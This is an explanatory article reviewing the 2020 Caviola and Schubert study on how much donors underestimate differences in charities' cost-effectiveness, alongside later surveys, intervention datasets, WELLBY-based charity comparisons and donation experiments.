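# Donors' beliefs about how much charities differ in effectiveness: the 2020 study by Caviola, Schubert and colleagues

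## What donors, effective altruists and experts believe about the difference

Lay people think the best charities for the world's poor do about 1.5 to 2 times as much good per dollar as the average one, while the median expert estimates 100 times. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2020) reported this gap in *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities’ effectiveness* after surveying American online workers, people on the Oxford campus, effective altruists and specialists in global poverty.

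A charity's cost-effectiveness is how much good it does per dollar, and the 2020 surveys counted that good in lives saved. The cost-effectiveness ratio is the cost-effectiveness of the best charity divided by that of an average one. A donor who picks an average charity gives up a third of the good the money could have done if the ratio is 1.5, and 99 percent if it is 100. The claim that the ratio is large is central to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good possible with given resources. "Lay people" here are respondents whom the researchers did not recruit as experts on charity evaluation or as effective altruists.

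The surveys address what Caviola and colleagues call the puzzle of ineffective giving. Americans gave $410 billion to charity in 2017, more than 2 percent of GDP, so people do make sacrifices to help others, but most of the money does not go to the charities that help most. Earlier experiments found that people pick the most effective option more often when they invest for themselves than when they donate.

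Psychologists have offered two broad explanations for ineffective giving. Donors may care more about a particular cause, such as cancer, than about how much good they do, or they may want to be effective but not know how. Most research on the second explanation has looked at biases in handling information, such as scope neglect, the tendency to respond weakly to the number of people at stake. Caviola and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that donors start with wrong information. *The many obstacles to effective giving*, a companion paper that Caviola and Schubert published with Jason Nemirow a few months earlier, had already examined other mistaken beliefs, about disaster charities, local charities and dividing a donation between several recipients. Only the later paper examined beliefs about how much charities differ in effectiveness.

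### Three questions and four samples

Respondents read an explanation of cost-effectiveness and then a description of two unnamed charities. Charity A was the most cost-effective of all charities that help the world's poorest people, and Charity B was of average cost-effectiveness among them.

Suppose a respondent believes that Charity A does with $1,000 what Charity B needs $1,500 to do. In the "tipping point" question, respondents state how much money Charity B would need to save as many lives as Charity A saves with $1,000. This respondent answers $1,500, which gives a ratio of 1.5. In the "explicit comparison", respondents state how many times more cost-effective Charity A is, and the answer should again be 1.5. In the "cost per life" question, they estimate how much it costs each charity to prevent one death in a poor country. Answers of $200 and $300, for example, also give a ratio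 of 1.5.

In Study 1 the researchers asked 210 Americans all three questions on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded 42 who failed an attention check or rated the average charity above the best one. The medians for the remaining 168 were 1.5 on the tipping point, 2 on the explicit comparison and 1.6 on the cost per life. People who had donated in the previous year, about four in five of the sample, gave much the same answers as those who had not, so giving does not seem to correct the estimate. About one respondent in ten had heard of effective altruism, and about as many had heard of GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends a few of them.

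Respondents in Study 1 also estimated how effectiveness is distributed across charities. On average, they thought that 22 percent of charities are at least 90 percent as effective as the very best, and that 48 percent are within 10 percent of the average. Together, these estimates imply that the best charities are at most about 2.9 times as effective as the average, provided that no charity does net harm. The low ratios are therefore consistent with people's other beliefs about charities and don't seem to result from confusion over one awkward question.

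Study 2 repeated the tipping-point question with 208 people on the University of Oxford campus, and the researchers kept 200 of them in the sample. The median answer was 2, with the middle half of answers between 1.5 and 4. In the abstract, Caviola and colleagues give 1.5 for both studies, but that matches only the lowest of the four medians for laypeople, so "about 1.5 to 2" is the better summary.

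In Study 3, the researchers included the tipping-point question in an online survey circulated through effective altruist newsletters, forums and Facebook groups. The question was in an optional part near the end, which 1,139 of the 2,601 participants completed. The researchers excluded 278 of these for failing a comprehension check or entering something other than a number. The median answer among the remaining 861 was 50. The sample favored people patient enough to complete the optional part. Many had presumably already read in effective altruist literature that charities differ greatly, so their answers show what effective altruists believe but are weak independent evidence that the belief is true.

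Study 4 surveyed experts in health economics, international development and charity evaluation. The researchers found them by searching the academic literature on interventions against global poverty and by approaching professional organisations that evaluate charities. They then asked respondents to name other experts (snowball sampling). They recruited 78 people, of whom 33 did not finish or said they were not experts. The other 45 answered the explicit comparison, and their median answer was 100.

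| Sample | Question | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Mean | Largest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 168 MTurk workers | Tipping point | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.63 | 5 |
| Study 1 | Explicit comparison | 1.5 | 2 | 2.85 | 9.32 | 200 |
| Study 1 | Cost per life | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 597 | 100,000 |
| Study 2: 200 people at Oxford | Tipping point | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 56 | 10,000 |
| Study 3: 861 effective altruists | Tipping point | 10 | 50 | 100 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ |
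| Study 4: 45 experts | Explicit comparison | 14 | 100 | 200 | 10,857 | 450,000 |

The means in the table are close to useless because single extreme answers dominate them. One expert answered 450,000, which contributes 10,000 to the expert mean of 10,857. In Study 1, a single ratio of 100,000 accounts for 595 of the mean of 597. One extreme answer barely affects the median, which depends only on the middle of the ranked answers.

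Three-quarters of the experts put the ratio at 14 or more, while three-quarters of lay people put it at 4 or less, so the two groups barely overlap. But the experts disagreed a good deal among themselves. The middle half of their answers spans a factor of 14, and the lowest was just under 2, roughly what a lay person would guess.

### What people think it costs to save a life

Respondents also underestimated the cost of saving a life, an error Caviola and colleagues had not expected. The median respondent in Study 1 thought that the best charity could save a life for $100 and an average one for $150. The paper cites a GiveWell estimate of about $2,000 for the most cost-effective charities, which is about 20 times the median answer for the best charity.

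GiveWell's estimates have since risen. As of September 2025, its *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost per life saved at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for malaria nets. These estimates are 35 to 55 times the lay guess.

The confusion may come partly from the price of the goods, which charities often advertise. A bed net costs about $6, and a year of vitamin A for one child costs about $2. But most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it, so it takes roughly 900 nets to save one life, based on GiveWell's numbers.

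### How far the measurements can be trusted

The researchers never said whether "average" meant the mean charity or the typical one. This hardly matters for someone who thinks all charities are within a factor of two or three of each other, but it can matter a lot for an expert. Suppose ninety-nine charities save one life per million dollars and one saves a hundred. The best is 100 times as cost-effective as the median charity but only about 50 times as cost-effective as the mean, because the one outlier doubles the mean. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large values account for much of the total and pull the mean far above the median. Two people who agree on every fact about these charities could therefore answer 50 and 100, which happen to be the median answers of the effective altruists and the experts, respectively.

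Effective altruists answered the tipping-point question and experts answered the explicit comparison, so the gap between their answers is weak evidence that they disagree. The experts' figure of 100 is better compared with the lay median of 2, which also comes from the explicit comparison, than with the lay figure of 1.5, which comes from the tipping point. The experts' figure is still fifty times the lay median.

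The experts had another advantage, because the researchers told them, but not the lay respondents, that the question was meant for lay people, that it might be underspecified, and that they should interpret it as best they could. An expert might reasonably have taken this as permission to choose the most interesting reading, and the published results do not show which readings the experts chose.

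Readers also cannot tell how many of the experts came from evaluators whose work presupposes large differences between charities. According to the *Supplementary Information for Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness*, the researchers included an optional question about where the experts worked but withheld the answers for privacy. Snowball sampling also tends to bring in people who know and agree with each other. The experts' ratings of their own expertise did not correlate significantly with their estimates, but the researchers excluded two outliers from the 45 experts, and with 43 people only a fairly strong correlation would have been significant.

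In Study 1, the researchers excluded respondents who rated the average charity above the best. This removed every ratio below 1, so it could only raise the lay median, towards the experts' estimate. The effect is small, because even if all 42 excluded people had made that error, including them would leave the tipping-point median between 1.3 and 1.5.

It is also odd that no tipping-point answer in Study 1 exceeded 5. The same 168 people gave answers as high as 200 on the explicit comparison, and one tipping-point answer in Study 2 was equivalent to 10,000. The survey form may have capped the answer at $5,000, though neither the article nor its supplement mentions a limit. A cap would explain why the mean for this question is so low, but it would not have changed the median, since three-quarters of respondents answered 2 or less.

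The authors suggest in the *Supplementary Information* that many people have no belief about the ratio before a researcher asks for one, and that this may be why just telling people the true figure sometimes doesn't change how they give. If so, an answer of 1.5 could be a modest number that a respondent makes up on the spot because it seems safe.

Another experiment in the supplement offers some reassurance. The researchers told each of four groups of MTurk workers, about 400 people in all, that the best charities were 1.05, 1.5, 10 or 100 times as effective as the average, and asked how surprised they were on a scale from 1 to 7. Mean surprise was lowest at 1.5 (3.7) and higher at 1.05 (4.5), 10 (4.8) and 100 (5.6). If people had no expectation, or merely found big numbers startling, 1.05 should not have surprised them more than 1.5 did. They seem to expect something near 1.5, even if they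 have never put it into words.

### Later surveys

MTurk workers and people on a university campus do not represent the public, and a sample of 168 is small. Two later surveys are much larger.

In May 2024 the *Survey of Australians on Giving Effectively* asked 1,059 Australians to compare the "best" and "average" global health charity programs. The best were judged 1.44 times as effective. The question was close to the original, but asked about programs rather than charities and global health rather than helping the world's poorest. Giving What We Can, a network whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities, also reports the figure in its blog post *The general population cares more about effective giving than you might think* (2024). The post says respondents thought this "on average", which could refer to the mean or the median. If it is a mean, hardly anyone can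 have given a large number, because a single answer of 500 would have lifted it above 1.44 even if everybody else had answered 1.

The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that ranks charities by their effect on people's wellbeing, added a question to an April 2025 poll of 1,999 people, a sample representative of the United States, run by the research recruitment company Prolific. The question closely followed the explicit comparison in the 2020 study, but it measured cost-effectiveness by happiness created instead of lives saved, and it asked about all charities instead of those that help the world's poorest. The median answer was 3. Five people gave answers between 200 and 100,000, and most of the others gave far lower ones.

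The Institute compares its figure of 3 with the earlier study's 1.5, but the matching figure from the explicit comparison is 2, so lay estimates rose less than it appears. They arguably should have risen much more, because asking about every charity in the world includes those that work in rich countries, where a dollar buys less help, and this ought to widen the true gap between the best and the average. Respondents either did not think of this or thought it made little difference.

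The finding about lay people has held up across three countries, several wordings and a representative sample, with every central estimate between 1.4 and 3. But the expert figure rests on one survey of 45 people. In *One year on* (2026), the Happier Lives Institute wrote that the claim of a hundredfold difference had lacked direct evidence until its own research.

### Why people might underestimate the ratio

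Caviola and colleagues offer three explanations and tested none of them.

People may confuse effectiveness with low overhead, where overhead is the share of a charity's budget spent on administration. Overhead does not vary enormously between charities. If one charity spends 5 percent of its income on administration and another spends 35 percent, the first has about 1.5 times as much left for its work, which is close to the lay estimate. People who judge charities this way overlook how the remaining money is used, which accounts for most of the difference in effectiveness. Charities tackle different problems with different interventions, or specific kinds of help, such as distributing bednets.

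There is good evidence that donors attend to overhead. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) found that many people prefer a charity with low overhead to a more cost-effective one, partly because overhead is easier to judge. Many reversed their preference when they saw the two side by side. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) repeated a set of older experiments with 1,403 Americans and again found a clear preference for charities that seem to waste less. But both papers concern what donors prefer, and neither shows that people who think about overhead estimate a lower ratio between charities' effectiveness.

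The second explanation is that people draw a false analogy with shops. Prices for similar products rarely differ by more than a factor of about 1.5, because a seller who charged a hundred times the going rate would soon go bankrupt. Shoppers learn to expect this and may expect the same of charities. But donors do not reliably give more to charities that achieve more, so an ineffective charity can survive as long as it raises money. Caviola and colleagues suggest also asking people how much private companies differ in effectiveness. If people underestimate those differences too, the error has little to do with charity in particular.

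The last explanation is that people underestimate the ratio because they think far too well of the average charity. Someone who believes that an average charity saves a life for $150 will find it hard to imagine a much better one. A charity 100 times better would have to save a life for $1.50, which is less than GiveWell's figure for the cost of giving one child vitamin A for a year. The cost-per-life answers are consistent with this explanation. If the best charities save a life for $2,000 and the experts' ratio of 100 is right, an average charity needs $200,000. The lay guess of $100 for the best charity is then too low by a factor of 20, and the guess of $150 for the average one is too low by a factor of more than 1,300.

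## How large the differences between charities really are

Showing that lay people are wrong requires measurements, but the experts in the 2020 study gave opinions. Most of the available data compare interventions, not charities. A charity's cost-effectiveness can differ from that of the intervention it delivers, because it also depends on where the charity works and how well it runs its programs.

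### Health interventions in poor countries

The best-known dataset is the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), published by the World Bank in 2006. It compares just over 100 health interventions, from surgery for an AIDS-related cancer to free condoms, by how many disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) they avert per dollar. A DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, and years lived with a disability count in proportion to its severity. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Ord (2013) gives the example of a condition that leaves someone deaf for ten years and then kills them five years early. Deafness has a weight of about a third, so the condition causes a loss of 5 + (10 × 1/3), or about 8.3 DALYs.

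The interventions in DCP2 range from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, a 15,000-fold difference. Donors learn more from comparing the best interventions with a middling one, because the ratio of best to worst grows without limit as the worst intervention's effect approaches zero. Benjamin Todd made this comparison for DCP2 and every similar dataset he could find. His review, *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), was written for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. The table gives his figures for six datasets. "Best" means the mean of the top 2.5 percent, which in DCP2 is only about three interventions, so these figures are noisy.

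| Dataset | Benefit | Median | Mean | Best | Best ÷ median | Best ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCP2, health in poor countries | DALYs averted per $1,000 | 5 | 23 | 250 | 52 | 11 |
| Third edition (DCP3) | DALYs averted per $1,000 | 4 | 17 | 170 | 38 | 10 |
| UK public health | Healthy years gained per £1,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 120 | 15 |
| Climate change | Tonnes of CO₂ avoided per $1,000 | 10 | 23 | 180 | 18 | 8 |
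| Education in poorer countries | Adjusted school years per $100 | 0.64 | 7.1 | 140 | 220 | 20 |
| UK education | Months of schooling per £100 | 3.75 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The best interventions in DCP2 are about 50 times as cost-effective as the median one, but only 11 times as cost-effective as the mean. The reason is the heavy tail, which pulls up the mean. Cost-effectiveness is a product of several factors, such as how many people are at risk, how often the treatment works and how many treatments a dollar buys. Products of this kind tend to follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. For such a distribution,

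mean ÷ median = exp(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of cost-effectiveness. With a σ of 0.5, the mean is only 1.13 times the median, but with a σ of 2 it is 7.4 times. In DCP3, σ is about 1.7, so the formula predicts a ratio of 4.1, and the actual ratio is 17 ÷ 4, or about 4.3. DCP2 fits less well. Its σ of 2.2 implies a ratio of 11.5, but the actual one is 4.6. The worst intervention in DCP2 is 250 times below the median and the best is only 60 times above it, and very poor interventions raise σ without moving the mean much.

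In the same data, the best interventions can be 50 or 11 times as good as the "average", depending on whether that means the median or the mean. The median is the right comparison for a donor who already supports a typical intervention, and the mean is right for one who picks at random, since a random pick sometimes lands on one of the best. Large ratios are also harder to reach with the mean, because the top 2.5 percent can be at most 40 times as good as the mean, even if everything else achieves nothing, and only the top 1 percent or less can be 100 times as good.

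Several other fields have spreads as large as DCP2's, but the spread in UK education is smaller. Todd suggests that the education dataset covers a narrower range of interventions, and that most of its figures come from meta-analyses, which pool many studies and so contain less random error. If he is right about the error, part of the spread in the other datasets is probably noise.

### Why donors gain less than the data suggest

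Options that look best on noisy estimates tend to look worse when someone measures them again, which statisticians call regression to the mean. An intervention usually tops a ranking partly because it is very good and partly because the errors happened to favor it.

Estimates of charities' effectiveness can have large errors. 80,000 Hours cites work by the economist Eva Vivalt, who found that a new study's result typically differs by almost 100 percent from the average of earlier, similar studies. Professional evaluators also disagree. When the grantmaker Coefficient Giving compared its estimates with GiveWell's in 2025, the two differed by only 11 percent on average for GiveWell's grants but roughly threefold for Coefficient Giving's.

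In Coefficient Giving's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* (2019), Alexander Berger looked at five compilations of cost-effectiveness estimates, including both editions of *Disease Control Priorities*. The estimates in each were roughly lognormally distributed, and an intervention one standard deviation better than another was 5 to 10 times as cost-effective. He warned that errors probably inflate this figure a good deal. If half of the variance in the logarithms is error, the best guess is that an intervention's true advantage over the median is half its measured advantage on the logarithmic scale, which means taking the square root of the measured ratio. An intervention that measures 50 times as good as the median is then probably only about 7 times as good.

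Nobody knows how much of the variance is error, and the answer greatly affects the top figures. The researcher Greg Lewis estimates that they should fall by about half if estimates and true values have a correlation of 0.9. Todd repeated the calculation with a correlation of 0.5, and the figures fell by a factor of 50. Researchers he spoke to thought the figures should fall by at least half, and perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

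The estimated cost-effectiveness of bednets has fallen sharply since DCP2, which put it at 90 DALYs averted per $1,000. By 2022, GiveWell estimated that nets could save a life for a little under $5,000 in some countries. If saving a life averts 30 DALYs, that is about 6 DALYs per $1,000, a 15-fold fall. The newest estimate is similar. In *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026), GiveWell expects a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to avert 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. On the same assumption, that is about 7 DALYs per $1,000.

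For the same grant, GiveWell's researchers did find evidence that nets work. They compared nearby households on either side of provincial borders, where one side had recently received nets and the other had not. They report in *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* (2026) that the campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths.

At 6 or 7 DALYs per $1,000, bednets seem barely better than the DCP2 median of 5, but nobody has examined the median interventions as closely as GiveWell has examined nets, and their estimates might also fall if someone did. The bednet case shows that estimates for the best interventions were too high by about a factor of ten, but it doesn't show how much the ratio between the best and the average should shrink.

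The fall is also partly due to other funders having already taken the best opportunities. Childhood vaccination was among the most cost-effective interventions in the data, but the Gates Foundation and international aid agencies now pay for nearly all of it, so a new donor has to choose from what is left. Even with nets, a donor partly replaces money that others would have spent. GiveWell's grant will help to distribute 92 million nets, but GiveWell thinks 46 million would have reached people anyway.

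### What the datasets leave out

Other omissions may make the data understate the spread. Trials are expensive, so researchers mostly test ideas that already look promising, and the hopeless ones never enter a dataset. The datasets also exclude most research, lobbying and other work that is hard to measure in advance, which may include the best options. Ord estimates that eradicating smallpox cost less than $15 per life saved, better than anything in DCP2, but this is a judgment in hindsight, and the campaign could have failed.

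Charities can also differ more than interventions do. The death rate from malaria in Burkina Faso is about five times that in Kenya and 50 times that in India, so two charities that hand out identical nets in different countries can have very different results. Todd thinks the quality of the organisation matters less, with perhaps a twofold difference between plausibly good ones.

Todd estimates that the best measurable interventions in a field are 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the mean, and he thinks the lower end is more likely. Including interventions that are hard to measure might widen the gap by another factor of 2 to 10, though he says this is mostly an impression. He offers three reasons why the experts in the 2020 study gave a higher figure, 100 times. They were asked about the single best charity, while his estimate is for the top 2.5 percent. They may have taken "average"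 to mean the median, and they may have been thinking of past results without correcting for regression to the mean. He adds that it would be reasonable to trust the experts over him.

### Comparisons between charities

In *Giving to others*, a chapter of the 2025 *World Happiness Report*, Plant, McGuire and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier research testing the hundredfold claim on charities. They measured benefit in wellbeing-years (WELLBYs), each equal to a one-point rise on a 0 to 10 wellbeing scale for one person for one year. Friendship Bench, for example, offers talking therapy in Zimbabwe at about $17 per person. The researchers estimate that each course creates 0.8 WELLBYs for the patient and their household, so a WELLBY costs about $21.

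They found 24 evaluations by four evaluators, including the Happier Lives Institute, where they work. They ranked 19 of these, leaving out hypothetical charities and the rough estimates they had made for the chapter. The cost of a WELLBY ranged from $9 for Pure Earth, which campaigns against lead in cosmetics in Ghana, to $8,691 for Football Beyond Borders, which offers tutoring and football to British schoolchildren, a 942-fold difference. The five most cost-effective charities all work in poorer countries and averaged $18 per WELLBY, compared with $2,553 for seven UK charities, a 142-fold difference.

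Much of the gap comes from where the charities work. According to a later post by the Happier Lives Institute, a course of therapy costs about $1,200 in Britain's health service and $45 at StrongMinds, a charity that runs a similar program in Uganda.

Differences between evaluators might explain some of the gap too. The Happier Lives Institute counts benefits to the rest of a household, which most of the others do not. For GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, this raises the estimated benefit of a $1,000 transfer from 2.1 WELLBYs to 9.2. But the Institute also lowers its estimates by discounting weak evidence more heavily than the others do. Charities differ a lot even when the same evaluator assesses them. The best was 5 times as cost-effective as the worst in Pro Bono Economics' assessments, 13 times in State of Life's, 14 times in the Institute's and 44 times in those of the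 economist Christian Krekel and his colleagues.

The 142-fold gap depends heavily on the choice of average. Plant and colleagues averaged the cost of a WELLBY, which gives the most weight to the least cost-effective charities. Averaging WELLBYs per $1,000 instead gives about 63 for the top five and 3.8 for the UK charities, a 17-fold gap. This second average is the better measure for a donor who would otherwise pick a UK charity at random. Plant and colleagues acknowledge in a note to the chapter that the two methods can give different results.

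The Happier Lives Institute has since turned the chapter into a review that it updates as new evaluations appear. The 2026 version again has 24 evaluations, though not the same ones. It uses geometric means, which average the logarithms and give the same ratio whichever way round one calculates. By this method, the top five are 66 times as cost-effective as the UK charities. The old method would still give about 139, so the new evidence has hardly changed the gap.

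The Institute nevertheless thinks that 66 is too low. The UK charities in the sample volunteered for an outside evaluation, so they are probably better than the ones most people give to. To cover more typical giving, its researchers roughly estimated the cost-effectiveness of guide dogs and of help for homeless people. Guide Dogs UK spent £73.9 million in 2023 and formed 469 new partnerships, or nearly $200,000 per partnership. If a dog works for seven years and raises its owner's life satisfaction by 0.69 points, it creates 4.83 WELLBYs, at over $40,000 each. Cash for homeless people in Vancouver cost about $20,000 per WELLBY, and housing cost $35,000.

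On average, these three options cost more than 3,000 times as much per WELLBY as Pure Earth. The Institute "somewhat" split the difference between its comparisons to reach a round figure of 1,000, which is a judgment rather than the result of a formula. The midpoint between 66 and 3,222 (the ratio in the Institute's chart) is about 1,600 arithmetically and 460 on a logarithmic scale.

There are good reasons to be cautious about all these figures. The 24 evaluations are a small sample that wasn't chosen to be representative. They include no large charity such as Oxfam, which ran 727 programs in 2023. The guide dog figure comes from three small studies that compared blind people with and without dogs, and one of them found that the owners were worse off. The homelessness figures leave out savings to public services, although the Vancouver trial found that the cash paid for itself by reducing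 the use of shelters.

The figures of 942 and 3,222 also depend on Pure Earth, which ranks first on the basis of two studies that did not establish cause and effect. Regression to the mean is a reason to doubt such a high estimate when the evidence is this weak. The seven highest estimates in the Happier Lives Institute's review are its own, and it recommends some of those charities to donors. It deliberately searches for the best charities, so its high scores needn't indicate bias, but an independent check would be very useful.

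The review also leaves out charities that mainly save lives, which are the ones the 2020 study asked about. Their value in WELLBYs depends on philosophical questions, such as how bad it is to die young. In the Happier Lives Institute's *Against Malaria Foundation comprehensive summary*, saving one life is worth from 20 to 267 WELLBYs. At the Institute's assumed cost of $2,941 per life saved, bednets cost between $11 and $147 per WELLBY.

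### Which comparisons give 10, 100 and 1,000

Comparing the best options in a field with the mean gives a ratio of about 10, before any correction for error. The charity data give a similar ratio. In the 2026 review, Pure Earth creates 6 times as many WELLBYs per dollar as the mean of all 24 charities, and 19 times as many as the median.

A ratio near 100 can come from comparing the best interventions with the median in uncorrected data, as in UK public health, or from comparing rich countries with poor ones. Coefficient Giving made the second comparison using only incomes, which were about $34,000 a year for the average American and $290 for the average GiveDirectly recipient. If doubling anyone's income does them the same amount of good, a dollar is worth roughly 100 times as much to the recipient. In GiveWell's 2018 estimates, its top charities were 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly,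 which makes them 500 to 1,500 times as cost-effective as giving cash to an average American. The Happier Lives Institute's ratio of 1,000 similarly compares the best charities in poor countries with ordinary giving in rich ones.

But the 2020 study's question covered only charities that help the world's poorest people, so the gap between rich and poor countries can't justify the experts' answer of 100. Among the nine charities in the 2026 review that work in poorer countries, Pure Earth is only 2.5 times as cost-effective as the mean and 2.9 times as cost-effective as the median. These figures surely understate the true ratio, because the Institute included most of the nine in its search for the best charities. A ratio of 10 or more is plausible for the study's question, and 100 is possible if "average" means the median, but no one has measured a representative sample of poverty charities.

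None of these comparisons gives 1.5. The closest is UK education, where the best interventions are 2.2 times as cost-effective as the mean.

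## What donors do when they are told the difference

Donors who think charities differ little in effectiveness have little reason to look for the best one. If this belief causes ineffective giving, correcting it should change where people donate. Caviola and colleagues tested this in Study 5, the last experiment in their 2020 article, and in five more experiments published only in the supplement.

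### Study 5

The researchers told one group of MTurk workers that the best charities are 1.5 times as effective as the average, roughly what lay people already believe. They told a second group that the figure was 100, the experts' median estimate, and gave a third group no figure. All 423 participants then read about two hypothetical charities that distribute medicine in an African town, one against chikungunya and the other against West Nile virus. As in the surveys, Charity A was the most cost-effective and Charity B was average. Participants could give all of a hypothetical $100 to A, or give $60 to A and $40 to B.

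Of the people told the ratio was 100, 55.6 percent gave everything to the best charity, compared with 38.0 percent of those told it was 1.5 and 37.3 percent of those given no figure. The last two shares are almost the same, which fits with people assuming a ratio near 1.5 when given none. The difference between the 1.5 and 100 groups is statistically significant, but with about 140 people per group, the true effect could be from about 6 to 29 percentage points.

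Splitting, or dividing a donation between charities, always loses in this task. Suppose Charity B does one unit of good per dollar and Charity A does r units. Giving everything to A does 100r units of good, and splitting does 60r + 40. At a ratio of 1.5 that is 150 against 130, so giving everything does 15 percent more good. At 100 it is 10,000 against 6,040, or 66 percent more. A higher ratio makes splitting more costly, but a donor who cared only about doing good would never split at any ratio above 1. (A very rich donor might exhaust Charity A's best opportunities, but not with $100.)

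Caviola and colleagues suggest two reasons why the ratio mattered anyway. People may want to be fair to both charities, but give this up when a fair split would do too much less good. Or they may wrongly think that a charity that is 1.5 times as effective should get 1.5 times as much money. At a ratio of 1.5, this rule gives $60 and $40, which is the split on offer. At a ratio of 100, it gives about $99 and $1, and the closest option is giving everything to the more effective charity. Some participants who chose that option may therefore have been following the mistaken rule, and the results of Study 5 can't be used to distinguish them from people who understood the stakes.

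All three groups also knew which charity was best, and real donors usually don't. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of being told the size of the gap. If the ratio really is 100, the choices of the group that heard 100 would do about 9 percent more good than those of the group that heard 1.5.

### Five experiments in the supplement

The *Supplementary Information for Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness* reports the largest effect. In that study, 236 MTurk workers chose which of five real charities should receive $100. They knew that one was among the most cost-effective and the other four were average, and they could give up $50 of the $100 to find out which was which. The share who paid was 14.8 percent when the top charity was described as 1.5 times as cost-effective as the average ones, and 60.0 percent when it was described as 100 times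 as cost-effective.

Both groups mostly chose well. If the best charity is r times as effective as the others, a donor who pays to find out which it is has $50 left to give and does 50r units of good. A donor who guesses has a one-in-five chance of picking it and does 100 × (0.2r + 0.8) units on average. At a ratio of 1.5, paying does 75 units of good and guessing does 110. At a ratio of 100, paying does 5,000 and guessing does 2,080. Paying and guessing do equal good at a ratio of about 2.7, so someone who believes the ratio is 1.5 or 2 is right not to pay. This is the best evidence that the misconception matters, because it shows how a low estimate can make it seem sensible not to find out which charity is best.

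Some participants seem to have cared about things other than effectiveness. About 17 percent of those who paid gave to a charity other than the best one. Of those who didn't pay, fewer than 5 percent picked the best charity, compared with the 20 percent expected from random guessing, so they presumably chose names or causes they liked. The researchers donated only $100 in total, divided in proportion to the average choice, so each participant controlled about 42 cents. They also warn that the task made costs and benefits unusually easy to compare.

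A later experiment with nearly 2,000 American adults also found that the price of information affects giving. Participants chose one of ten hypothetical charities and could buy data on the charities' impact per dollar, using either their own budget or a partner's. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Outsourcing cost of impact data could mean 13 percent more bang*, donations had about 13 percent more impact on average when the partner paid, although the total amount spent was the same.

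In the second supplementary experiment, 515 people divided $100 as they liked between a top charity and an average one. They gave the top charity an average of $64.21 at a ratio of 1.05, $65.42 at 1.5, $70.81 at 10 and $70.35 at 100. None of these differences is statistically significant. The $5 gap between 1.5 and 100 has a margin of error of more than $6, so the true gap could be zero or as large as Study 5's effect, which was about $7 in dollars. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and the supplementary one is too small to show that the ratio has no effect.

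People who weren't told the ratio gave the top charity an average of $57.09, significantly less than people who were told it was 10 or 100. This comparison arguably matters most to a campaigner, who has to choose between telling people the ratio and saying nothing, but it's hard to know how far to trust it. With nobody excluded, the supplement gives this group's mean as $66.79, which is too close to the other means to fit the significant differences it reports, so at least one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

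The researchers suspected that people don't notice how surprising a ratio of 100 is unless someone reminds them of what they had assumed. In the third experiment, 335 people again divided $100, and half of them also learned that most people believe the ratio is 1.5. Those who didn't get this reminder gave the top charity $48.60 when the ratio was 1.5 and $50.50 when it was 100. Those who did gave $42.50 and $63.70. The reminder raised donations by about $13 at a ratio of 100 and lowered them by about $6 at 1.5, so both changes contributed to the $21 gap. It may have worked for the reason the researchers suspected, but it may also have hinted at the answer they wanted.

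In the fourth experiment, 518 people decided how much of a $100 gift voucher they would donate, if they won it, to a single charity, Forever Angels, which gives formula milk to malnourished infants. They gave more when told the charity was one of the most cost-effective than when told it was average, but it made no difference whether they had heard that such charities are 1.5 or 100 times as effective.

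People may find it hard to use a number when they have nothing to compare it with. In Spiteri's *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?* (2022), British participants who saw only one charity offered £78.60 if it saved two lives per £100 and had low overhead, and £64.60 if it saved five lives per £100 and had high overhead. Participants who saw both charities gave £65.10 to the one that saved five lives and £34.90 to the other.

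The last experiment set arthritis research, which the researchers described as highly cost-effective, against cancer research, which they described as average. They expected people to prefer the cancer charity. Some of the 302 participants were told only the ratio between the charities' cost-effectiveness. They gave arthritis research an average of $53.01 when the ratio was 1.5 and $48.95 when it was 100. The rest also saw a graph and five sentences explaining how many "units of health" each division of the money would save. They gave $56.26 at the lower ratio and $68.03 at the higher one. That difference is barely significant, and the researchers write that they are not confident in it.

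| Experiment | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 100 | Significant difference? | Preregistered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 5: gave everything to the best charity | 38.0% | 55.6% | Yes | None mentioned |
| Paid $50 to find the best charity | 14.8% | 60.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Free division of $100 | $65.42 | $70.35 | No | None mentioned |
| Free division, ratio only | $48.60 | $50.50 | No | Yes |
| Free division, with reminder of the common belief | $42.50 | $63.70 | Yes | Yes |
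| Single charity | Not reported | Not reported | No | Yes |
| Arthritis or cancer, ratio only | $53.01 | $48.95 | No | Yes |
| Arthritis or cancer, consequences spelled out | $56.26 | $68.03 | Barely | Yes |

Participants' stated beliefs changed easily. In the free-division and single-charity experiments, the only two that report a check, the median participant repeated exactly the ratio they had heard. Repeating a number from a few minutes earlier doesn't prove that someone believes it, but the failures can't be explained by people missing the information.

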